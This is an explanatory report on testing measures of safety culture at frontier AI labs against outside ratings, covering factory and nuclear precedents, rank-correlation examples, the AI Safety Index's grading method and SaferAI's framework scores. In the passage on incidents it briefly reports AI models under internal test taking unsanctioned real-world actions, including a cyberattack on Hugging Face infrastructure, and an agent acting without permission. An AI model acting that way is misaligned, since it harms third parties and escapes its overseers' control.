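# Using outside ratings and expert judgement to test measures of safety culture at AI labs

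## What it means to check a culture measure against outside judgement

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it competes with other goals, such as speed or profit. The term comes from nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) traces it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which concluded that formal procedures needed a safety culture behind them. American investigators had reached a similar view after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which they blamed on management more than hardware. *NRC Safety Culture* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) quotes what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now looks for, a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals" to emphasise safety. It also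 names two plants, Millstone and Davis-Besse, where a climate in which warnings were ignored or punished led to severe safety problems.

The same concern now applies to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* on a government-commissioned study that found significant worry among lab workers about the safety of their own work. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that in Challenger, Bhopal and other disasters, insiders usually knew of the hazard, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting on it. They see the preconditions for such disasters, including a "no bad news" culture and permanent rush, throughout the technology industry.

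A good measure of a lab's safety culture might give a warning that no test of a model would. Writing a questionnaire that produces a safety culture score is easy, but finding out whether the score tracks anything is much harder, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with. Evaluators can instead compare it with the judgement of people outside the lab.

A survey measures safety climate, not the whole of a culture. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, describe safety climate as employees' shared perceptions of how safety management works in practice "at a particular moment in time". Neal and Griffin, in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, treat culture as broader because it also includes attitudes, values and behaviour. Specialists disagree about whether climate is one part of culture or a reflection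 of all of it, and many use the two terms loosely. If a respected safety researcher quits a lab the day before a survey goes out, scores may fall sharply even though nobody's habits have changed. An evaluator who wants to use a survey to draw conclusions about culture therefore needs to repeat it or add a second method.

### The instruments, and how few exist for AI labs

A culture instrument is a survey, interview scheme or set of indicators used to score a lab's safety culture. In a survey, staff rate how much they agree with each statement in a list, and the evaluator averages the answers. For example, Morrow and colleagues asked nuclear workers to rate the statement "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals."

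Interviews take longer than questionnaires but give more detail. An interviewer might ask an engineer to describe the last time a safety concern delayed a release, and what happened afterwards to the person who raised it. A second person then scores the answer against a written scale. Evaluators often combine the two methods. *When technology is not enough* (2025) describes a pilot assessment of cybersecurity culture in a safety-critical industrial company. The assessment paired a short anonymous questionnaire with voluntary interviews, and only the interviewers and their scribes could access the recordings.

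Behavioural indicators are counts of what people do. For example, the NRC counts the safety allegations it receives each year from each plant's staff. Morrow and colleagues read a sharp rise as a possible sign that staff no longer trust the plant's own channels. The same rise could also mean that staff feel free to speak, so even a simple count needs interpreting.

Little of this exists for AI labs. The nearest thing to a staff survey comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It invites staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymously, in five or ten minutes, about what stops people from speaking up, how their employers evaluate concerns and which channels they know of. Respondents can also book an interview. AIWI does not rank companies, and respondents need not name their employer.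 Those choices are sensible if the aim is to get frightened people to answer, but they mean the survey does not produce a score for each lab that anyone could check. Because people choose whether to respond, those with a grievance may also be more or less likely to take part than others, and nobody can tell which from the answers alone.

Other evaluators work from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies that labs publish, and its criteria include a "strong risk culture" and a "strong speak-up culture". xAI earned 50 percent on the first and 75 percent on the second. The 50 percent is based on a line in xAI's framework about surveying employees, but that survey covers their forecasts of AI progress, such as capability gains and benchmark results, and staff could complete it without mentioning how the company treats safety. The 75 percent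 is based on promises of anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. Such promises may well accompany a healthy culture, but a lab can publish them without making any employee feel safer.

The other work on safety culture at AI labs consists of proposals and obligations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors interview lab staff, read governance records and periodically make deep assessments of things that change slowly, including safety culture. The European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers the subject. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. The template includes a section on "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", so a lab that follows it has to say something about its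 culture. As of late 2026, however, no published instrument appears to turn the answers of a lab's own staff into a score for that lab.

### Criterion, convergent and discriminant validity

Anyone who builds a measure of safety culture has to show that it measures safety culture and not something else. Psychologists call this construct validity. *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, says that establishing it requires showing that the quality exists, that it differs from other qualities, and that the instrument measures only that quality.

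Part of the evidence comes from checking the survey against a criterion, which is an outside measure. Agreement with a criterion from the same period as the survey shows concurrent validity. Agreement with a later criterion shows predictive validity, which is harder to get and more valuable. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality, while discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of different qualities.

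A small example shows how these fit together. Take five invented labs and rank them from 1 (best) to 5 on four measures.

| Lab | Staff survey | Staff interviews | Outside rating | Satisfaction with pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two columns. For each lab, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* labs the correlation is

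ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The survey and the interviews give Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, which is convergent validity. The survey and the outside rating, here the criterion, give Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. The survey and satisfaction with pay give Σd² = 20 and ρ = 0, which is discriminant validity. Had the pay column followed the survey column closely, the evaluator would have to suspect that the survey measured general contentment.

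The example also shows how little a comparison of five labs can prove. Five labs can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of those rankings correlate with the survey's at 0.8 or higher. A rating unrelated to the survey would therefore do that well by chance about one time in fifteen.

Many researchers never run the outside comparison. Cooper and Phillips complain that most studies of safety climate stop once they have shown that scores differ between groups of employees, such as age groups. (They also call this "discriminant validity", but in a different sense from the one above.) Such differences show that the questionnaire can distinguish between groups of employees, but not whether it can distinguish a safe plant from a dangerous one.

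### Why judgement has to stand in for accidents

The natural way to test a safety measure is to compare it with the accident record. Serious accidents are extremely rare in nuclear power too, as Morrow and colleagues point out, so the industry relies on more frequent, less serious events, such as emergency shutdowns. These events are usable because the regulator and the industry define and count them the same way at every plant.

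AI labs have incidents too. Fortune (2026) reported that models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. But the few known incidents can't be turned into a rate, because no body counts incidents across labs by a common definition. A lab that looks hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will also seem to have more of them than a lab that does neither, so ranking labs by incidents could place the lab with the better culture lower.

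So evaluators fall back on judgement, which they can get from two sources. They can use a published rating, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades labs in six domains, or they can ask people who know the labs for fresh judgements. A published rating costs nothing to use and anyone can read its reasoning, but its makers chose the questions for their own purposes, and culture may be a small part of the grade. Fresh judgements can be about culture alone, but they take time and money, and the experts will have read the published ratings. With either source, the judges may have formed their views from the same documents and resignations that the culture measure uses, which would make their agreement with the measure partly circular.

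### Zohar's factories

Checking a climate survey against outside judges goes back to the start of the field. In 1980 Dov Zohar built a 40-item questionnaire and tried it on a stratified sample of 20 industrial organisations in Israel. In each factory, 20 production workers, drawn at random within strata, answered questions about topics such as managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of work pace, and whether safe conduct helped or hurt a worker's chance of promotion. Zohar averaged the answers to give each factory a climate score. Safety inspectors ranked the same factories on their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes, and Zohar used Spearman's correlation to compare the two rankings.

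Zohar compared climate scores with inspectors' judgements separately within each production category. A chemical works and a food factory face different dangers, so an inspector ranking both on one list would be comparing industries as much as safety programmes. Factories with higher climate scores tended to have programmes that the inspectors judged more effective. Workers' views of management attitudes, and of how much safety mattered in production generally, had the most influence on a factory's score.

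The result rests on only a few factories per ranking, because the twenty factories were split by category. The inspectors also judged safety programmes, which are related to safety climate but distinct from it. A factory could run a well-organised programme that its workers regard with contempt. Nor did agreement with the inspectors settle what the questionnaire measured. Zohar counted eight dimensions in it, but according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, when Brown and Holmes gave the same 40 items to American workers, three factors fitted the answers better than eight.

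A survey can agree with expert judgement and still be a poor guide to how people behave. Cooper and Phillips later used a version of Zohar's questionnaire twice, a year apart, at a packaging plant with 540 staff, while trained employees recorded how safely their workmates behaved. Belief in the importance of safety training predicted safe behaviour, but changes in climate scores over the year did not reliably match changes in behaviour.

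### Morrow, Koves and Barnes's reactors

Morrow and colleagues had far more data. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 people at American nuclear plants, about 100 chosen at random from each site's staff list, to take an online survey. Forty-eight percent responded. Setting aside incomplete answers left 2,876 responses from 63 sites, 97 percent of those then operating. The survey first had 110 statements, rated on a seven-point scale. The researchers used statistical tests to cut these to 60, in nine groups such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, and questioning attitude.

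Before averaging the answers, the researchers checked that people at the same site tended to answer alike and that sites differed from one another. Without such agreement, a site's score would be an average of individual opinions rather than a measure of something its staff shared. They then correlated each site's mean score with eleven measures of performance for 2010 and 2011. The main results for the overall score are below. An asterisk marks correlations that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and a negative number means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems.

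| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37* | −.27* |
| Safety allegations to the NRC | −.21 | −.36* |
| Inspection findings that point to a wider weakness | −.39* | −.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −.23 | −.30* |
| Impurities in plant systems (chemistry index) | −.27* | −.45* |
| Human error rate | −.36* | −.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −.11 | −.31* |
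| Workplace accident rate | .01 | −.25 |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, compared with about one expected by chance alone. The significant correlations were modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here was between 7 and 20 percent.

Some of these numbers are better evidence than others. The survey drew some of its statements from the NRC's inspection programme, so its agreement with inspection findings may partly reflect a shared idea of what a good plant looks like. Staff who answered in the summer of 2010 also knew about any shutdowns earlier that year, which could have influenced their answers. Neither concern applies much to the 2011 chemistry index, which had the strongest correlation. It tracks impurities in the pipework, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plant,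 and it was measured after the survey. As Morrow and colleagues acknowledge, one survey cannot establish that culture caused any of these outcomes.

Two of the failures are useful for designing an instrument for labs. The accident rate, which most people would try first, did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. It counts injuries to staff, which may have little to do with how carefully people run a reactor. Similarly, a count of minor mishaps at an AI lab could be a poor criterion for the culture that matters in a catastrophe. The other failure was a group of statements about the respondent's own duty, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns." Nearly everyone agreed strongly, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little relation to most performance measures. Statements about managers and colleagues worked better.

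The precedents also suggest how much agreement to expect. Morrow and colleagues cite reviews of earlier studies in which climate surveys correlated at −.22 to −.39 with accidents and injuries, but at .43 to .61 with employees' own reports of their safe behaviour. Part of that gap is probably method variance, the part of a score that comes from how it was measured, because when the same people fill in both questionnaires, their mood and their wish to look good affect both sets of answers. Expert rankings may be less noisy than event counts and so agree better with a survey. Even so, if a lab culture survey correlated at .9 with a published rating, the first check would be whether both drew on the same source.

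### What the inspectors could see

Factory inspectors can go into the factory, look at the machine guards, ask for the accident log and talk to workers without the manager present. The NRC's inspectors likewise work inside the plants they judge. This access made the criterion valuable in both studies, because the inspectors had their own evidence to compare with what the workers said.

Raters of AI labs mostly cannot observe directly how a lab works. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. When a lab gives assessors more access, it is usually under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the lab can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Raters cannot sit in on a meeting where someone argues for delaying a release, so they have to rely on the policy that governs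 such meetings, if the lab has published it, and perhaps an open letter from a former employee.

Agreement between a staff survey and an outside rating may therefore be weaker evidence for an AI lab than it was for Zohar's factories. Zohar's climate scores matched the inspectors' ranking, so two groups with separate views of the same factory had reached similar conclusions. If a lab's survey matches a rating compiled from public documents, staff and outsiders may only share an impression of the company, which both could have picked up from the news. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because staff may know of serious problems that no published policy reveals, or a lab with sound habits may publish little.

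### The order of the work

Much of the work in such a check therefore comes before any correlation is calculated. The evaluator first chooses a published rating and identifies which parts of it bear on culture, then traces the evidence behind the rating and the instrument, item by item, to see how much they share. The evaluator also checks who the raters are, who pays them and whether a general impression of a lab influences all their grades. Labs differ in what they disclose, most of all between China and the West, and the evaluator has to allow for that before reading a low grade as a sign of bad practice. It is worth testing whether the ratings agree with one another, and why, only after these steps. If too little independent evidence remains, the evaluator collects new judgements by a fixed procedure, ideally from people who have worked inside the labs. The last step is to compare the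 outside judgements with the instrument. The report should give the number of labs, the size of the agreement and the amount of evidence the two sides had in common.

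## How the AI Safety Index grades labs, and which parts bear on culture

The AI Safety Index is the obvious rating to try first. It covers nine labs, has appeared four times since 2024, and anyone can download the evidence its graders read. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. But culture is only a small part of what the graders look at. The evaluator needs to know how they decide the grades before comparing a culture instrument with any of them.

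### From evidence to a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute began by selecting labs based on how high their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

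The Index then collects evidence under 37 headings, called indicators. One covers whether a lab runs controlled trials of how much its model would help someone cause harm. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).

Most of the evidence is public. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and took some material from other organisations that assess labs. On 20 April they also sent each lab a questionnaire. The printed version has 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, though Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. The institute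 says it cannot check what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then read the evidence sheets. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, giving every lab one letter grade for each domain as a whole. No rule sets how much each indicator counts, so in governance, one expert may care most about a lab's legal structure and another about how it has treated whistleblowers. The sheets define each letter grade in absolute terms, so all nine labs could fail.

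The rest is arithmetic. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A− as 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. If *R* reviewers grade a domain, and reviewer *i* gives a lab the grade *g*ᵢ, the lab's domain score is

D = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R,

and its overall score is the plain average of its six domain scores,

S = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆) / 6.

Suppose five reviewers grade a lab's governance at B, B−, C+, C and C. Those grades are worth 3.0, 2.7, 2.3, 2.0 and 2.0, so the domain score is their average, 2.4. The six domains count equally, so governance makes up a sixth of the overall score, and its four indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

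### The Summer 2026 results

| Lab | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
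| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The index rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D− starts at 0.7. By the same rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. The scorecards in the Future of Life Institute's full report and on its website both give OpenAI a C, but the report's text gives it a C+. Evaluators can avoid this inconsistency by using the numerical scores.

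Labs are harder to compare on individual domains, because the full report gives only letter grades for these. An F covers any average from 0 to 0.69. Mistral's five Fs and one D− would average 0.12 if each letter stood for its exact value, but its overall score is 0.33, so some of those Fs must be averages that include a few better grades. In governance, four labs share an F, and the letters don't show which came closest to passing. Anyone who wants to use a single domain should ask the institute for the underlying averages.

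### Which indicators are close to culture

The institute's six domains mix culture with other topics, so the evaluator has to re-sort the indicators. The table below shows one way to do it, though a few indicators could reasonably go elsewhere.

| What the indicator looks at | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Something close to culture | 3 | Reporting culture and whistleblowing track record; risk governance; major safety incidents and the lab's response |
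| Documents and public commitments | 15 | The other three on safety frameworks; existential safety strategy; company structure; two on whistleblowing policies; published system prompts; published behaviour specifications; five on voluntary pledges and disclosures; serious incident reporting |
| Models and products | 7 | Four safety benchmarks; protection of safeguards against fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy |
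| Other company practices | 12 | Six on risk testing; internal monitoring of models; safety research; support for outside researchers; military use; leaders' openness about extreme risks; policy engagement |

The indicators about models are the easiest to rule out as measures of culture. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but a lab where nobody dares to raise a concern could still train a chatbot that refuses reliably. The indicators about company practices are harder to classify. A lab may pay for outside testing because its staff care about safety, or because a law or a large customer requires it. Culture probably influences many of these practices, but none of them measures it directly.

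The risk governance indicator gives limited evidence about culture, although one of its six lines is titled "Culture". Beside that title, the Future of Life Institute lists what the European Code of Practice counts as signs of a healthy risk culture, including leadership that gives safety priority, open challenge of risky decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. But the entries for the labs are mostly about reporting channels and safety teams. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, promises that staff can report violations to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of that policy. OpenAI lets employees read summaries of its internal safety advisers' test results and recommendations. Z.ai has a "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff. The entries don't show whether engineers do challenge decisions, or whether caution helps or hurts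 anyone's career, which is almost exactly what Zohar asked factory workers in 1980.

The incidents indicator, new in 2026, records harms linked to a lab's products and how the lab responded. An organisation's response to its own failures is a reasonable sign of its culture. Reviewers credited Alibaba, for example, with having "properly addressed" an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. But much of the domain's discussion of incidents concerns lawsuits and deaths, and a lab with hundreds of millions of users will face more of those than a lab with few users.

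### The reporting culture indicator

"Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" is the one indicator that aims squarely at culture. It sits in the governance domain and asks whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with confidence that someone will act on them. The Future of Life Institute names six kinds of evidence for it:

- documented whistleblowing cases
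- the use, scope and enforcement of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements
- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent
- evidence from third parties about psychological safety, meaning whether people feel able to speak up
- patterns of safety information leaking out of the company
- departures linked to how the company governs safety

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index are supposed to look at what companies have done, not what they promise in their policies. They are also supposed to give evidence from the last 24 months twice the weight of older cases, so that a lab gets credit for reform.

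The institute also describes best practice. A lab that meets this standard protects people who report safety problems and acts on their reports. It has publicly promised not to enforce old non-disclosure agreements on safety topics, and its leaders praise internal critics. It has had no credible cases of retaliation in the last 24 months and few leaks, because it deals with problems internally. In at least one anonymised survey, 70 percent or more of its staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear".

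That last item is a useful target and close to what a culture instrument would supply. But the institute sets no minimum response rate, and the people most afraid of speaking up might not answer. Morrow and colleagues got a 48 percent response rate from nuclear workers. At that rate, a lab where 70 percent of respondents agreed would meet the target with only 34 percent of its staff known to feel safe.

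The evidence sheet for July 2026 records the following.

| Lab | Main entries |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024; endorsed a California law with whistleblower protections in September 2025; no known retaliation since the Summer 2025 edition |
| OpenAI | Resignations over safety and disputes about non-disparagement and equity-clawback clauses, leading to a "Right-to-Warn" movement in June 2024; in January 2026, dismissal of an executive, for which the company cited sexual discrimination, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature |
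| Google DeepMind | An engineer's tribunal claim that Google dismissed him for protesting against military AI work for Israel, which Google disputes; two retaliation complaints from other parts of Google, one of which a judge dismissed |
| Meta | Action against a former director over a critical memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach of her non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI | A leak in July 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its chatbot, Grok |
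| Alibaba Cloud | Dismissal in 2021 of an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public record of incidents, disputes or leaks |

No entry mentions a staff survey, so reviewers had no data to check any lab against the 70 percent mark and had to judge the climate from individual cases.

Most of those cases concern harassment, military contracts, employees' privacy or a memoir, and have little to do with the safety of AI systems. They are still useful to an evaluator, because people who watch a colleague lose a job over one kind of complaint may keep quiet about other kinds. But the sheet can't show whether a company that handles harassment complaints badly also ignores warnings about a dangerous model. Two of the three Google cases come from sales and cloud staff, who may work under quite different managers from the people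 who build frontier models.

The blank entries are even harder to interpret. A lab with no recorded incidents may treat its critics well, may have frightened them into silence, or may get less attention from the press. The Future of Life Institute reports that the reviewers disagreed about this. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others pointed out that no one had reported retaliation there. All three labs got an F for governance.

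### What the published grades leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The way it picks indicators makes this likely. The July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) lists five criteria for choosing them, and one is that enough public evidence exists to grade the companies. Much of the best evidence about culture, such as what happens in launch meetings, would not meet this criterion because it isn't public.

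Culture can move the overall score only a little. Reporting culture is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so a reviewer who weighted the four equally would give it about 4 percent of the total. A lab that went from F to A on reporting culture alone would then gain 1.0 in governance and 0.17 overall, which is less than OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind.

No published grade isolates culture, because the reviewers grade whole domains. This makes the grades hard to use as a test of culture, since a company can do well on one part of the governance domain and badly on another. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, reviewers found that the companies' record with whistleblowers didn't match their written policies. The mismatch was clearest at Meta, whose policy scored reasonably well but whose treatment of a former director pulled its grade down. Its D+ reflects both, and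 nobody outside the panel knows how much weight each received.

The descriptions of the letter grades put further weight on documents. For governance, an A means "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels" with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems, and an F means no credible framework exists. Neither description mentions whether employees feel able to speak up.

The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. That may help reviewers to be frank, but it means outsiders can't tell how far they agreed. A lab would average 2.0 if four reviewers each gave it a C, or if two gave it an A and two gave it an F. Small gaps between scores deserve particular caution. If five people graded a domain and one of them raised a lab's grade by a single step, for example from C to C+, the lab's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba.

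Not knowing how well reviewers agree also makes any comparison with a culture instrument harder to read. Psychologists call the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences, as opposed to noise, its reliability. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey × reliability of rating).

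Suppose a survey and a rating would correlate at 0.8 if both were free of noise, and the survey's reliability is 0.8. The evaluator should then expect a correlation of about 0.68 if the rating's reliability is 0.9, but only about 0.51 if it is 0.5. An evaluator who finds 0.5 therefore can't tell whether the survey is measuring the wrong thing or the reviewers disagreed. Releasing the individual grades without the reviewers' names, or even one figure for agreement in each domain, would make it much easier to tell.

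### Four editions since 2024

*Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024) announced the first edition on 11 December 2024. That edition covered six labs and used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The Future of Life Institute cut the indicators to 33 in July 2025, when it added DeepSeek, and has since raised the number to 35 and then 37. The table gives each lab's overall score, with its rank in brackets. The first edition's figures come from the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and the December 2025 figures come from the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

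| Lab | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (1) | 2.64 (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (3) | 2.10 (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (2) | 1.76 (3) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) |
| Meta | 0.65 (6) | 1.06 (5) | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (4) | 0.62 (6) | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) |
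| xAI | 0.75 (5) | 1.23 (4) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (7) | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (9) |

The largest recent change is xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Alibaba also gained two places, even though its score went down, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further. The ranks exaggerate some small differences. In December 2025, the scores for fourth and sixth place differed by only 0.07.

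Part of the change in rank between Meta and xAI may come from whether each company answered the institute's questionnaire. In December 2025 xAI had answered it and Meta had not, and in July 2026 the reverse was true. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit on other indicators. The questionnaire can't be the whole explanation, since Meta also published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, and reviewers could still see some of what xAI had disclosed the year before.

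The top three labs have kept the same order since July 2025, but the order below them is unstable. Among the five other labs graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, the rank correlation between the two editions is only 0.10. If safety culture changes slowly, as Brundage and colleagues hold, most of that reshuffling within seven months reflects something else. An evaluator who relied on the ranking of the lower labs would get a very different answer depending on the edition.

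Governance grades may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the labs. In July 2025 the governance domain had a fifth indicator, on lobbying. By December the institute had moved policy work to the information sharing domain, and over the same period Anthropic's governance grade fell from A− to B−. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. DeepSeek and Z.ai each dropped from D to F in governance between those editions, even though the July 2026 sheet records no retaliation, dispute or leak at either company. Stricter reviewers could explain the drop, as could reviewers losing patience with labs that publish nothing.

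### Which parts could serve as a criterion

The Index has several strengths for this purpose. The institute publishes in full the evidence sheets that the reviewers read, so an evaluator who doubts a grade can reassess the evidence. It also publishes the companies' answers to its questionnaire. Of the 37 indicators in 2026, 35 carried over from the previous edition, so an evaluator can follow the same question over time even where the grades have shifted. The grading scales are absolute, so a lab doesn't earn a better grade merely because its rivals got worse.

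The two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the index's purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and that pressure may be working, which is a reason for caution about every part of the index. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only lab with a published whistleblowing policy, and the institute urged Anthropic to follow. Anthropic has since published one. This is good for Anthropic's employees, but it also means that a lab can raise its grade by publishing what the graders ask for. As more labs do that, the indicators about documents will become less useful for telling labs apart.

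The overall score is a poor benchmark for measures of safety culture because too little of it concerns culture, and some of the rest could mislead. For example, Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the method penalises labs that release their models openly and leave the safety controls to their customers. Whether or not that complaint is fair, it concerns a business model rather than culture. A staff survey could also agree closely with the overall score just because well-resourced labs do better on both.

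An evaluator could use the governance domain grade as a secondary check, since it is closer to safety culture and was produced by a panel of experts. The results won't differ much from those using the overall score, though. Ranked by letter, with ties sharing a rank, the nine labs' governance grades correlate at 0.91 with their overall scores. Four of the labs also tie at F, so the governance grades can't distinguish between them.

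The best option is probably to regrade the reporting culture indicator. The evaluator would recruit several graders who haven't seen the survey results, write a grading scale for climate rather than procedures, and have them grade each of the six kinds of evidence separately. Where the sheet has nothing on one kind, the graders should mark it as missing, since neither a good grade nor an F would be justified. They should grade cases about AI safety separately from harassment and pay disputes, so that readers can see whether the two grades agree. Publishing every grader's marks would show how closely the graders agree, which the institute does not disclose. The four safety benchmarks can then serve as a discriminant check, since the survey should agree with them much less closely than with the new grades.

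This has drawbacks. The new grades would carry the evaluator's authority rather than the panel's, and they would still depend on public reports that staff have also read. There would also be fewer labs to compare, because only six have anything recorded under reporting culture, and Alibaba's single entry dates from 2021. With nine labs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test. The threshold rises to 0.89 with six labs and to 1 with five.

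## Independent scorecards and commitment trackers, and what each one measures

The AI Safety Index combines whistleblowing, watermarking and chatbot benchmarks into one grade. Most other ratings are narrower, which can make them more useful, because an evaluator can tell what it means when a measure agrees with them. But most have little to do with culture, some are out of date, and the one that explicitly scores culture bases its score on company documents.

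### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a lab explains how it will identify, measure and limit the catastrophic risks of its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. SaferAI, a French AI risk management nonprofit, rates these documents. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria.

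The team adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, how it reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist, and the scorer picks 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 means the document doesn't mention the subject, and 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

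Weighted averages then turn the criterion scores into group scores. Anthropic's score for governance, for example, works out as

0.25 × 50 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63 + 0.05 × 72 ≈ 49 percent.

The six terms are decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board-level oversight, culture, and transparency. Governance makes up a quarter of the overall score.

Overall scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. The scores are low partly because the team deliberately held a young industry to the standard they would expect of a nuclear operator.

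One researcher gave the first scores in three of the groups, and a second did the same for governance. Two others then checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. SaferAI publishes the reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, which makes its ratings easier to check than most other ratings of AI labs.

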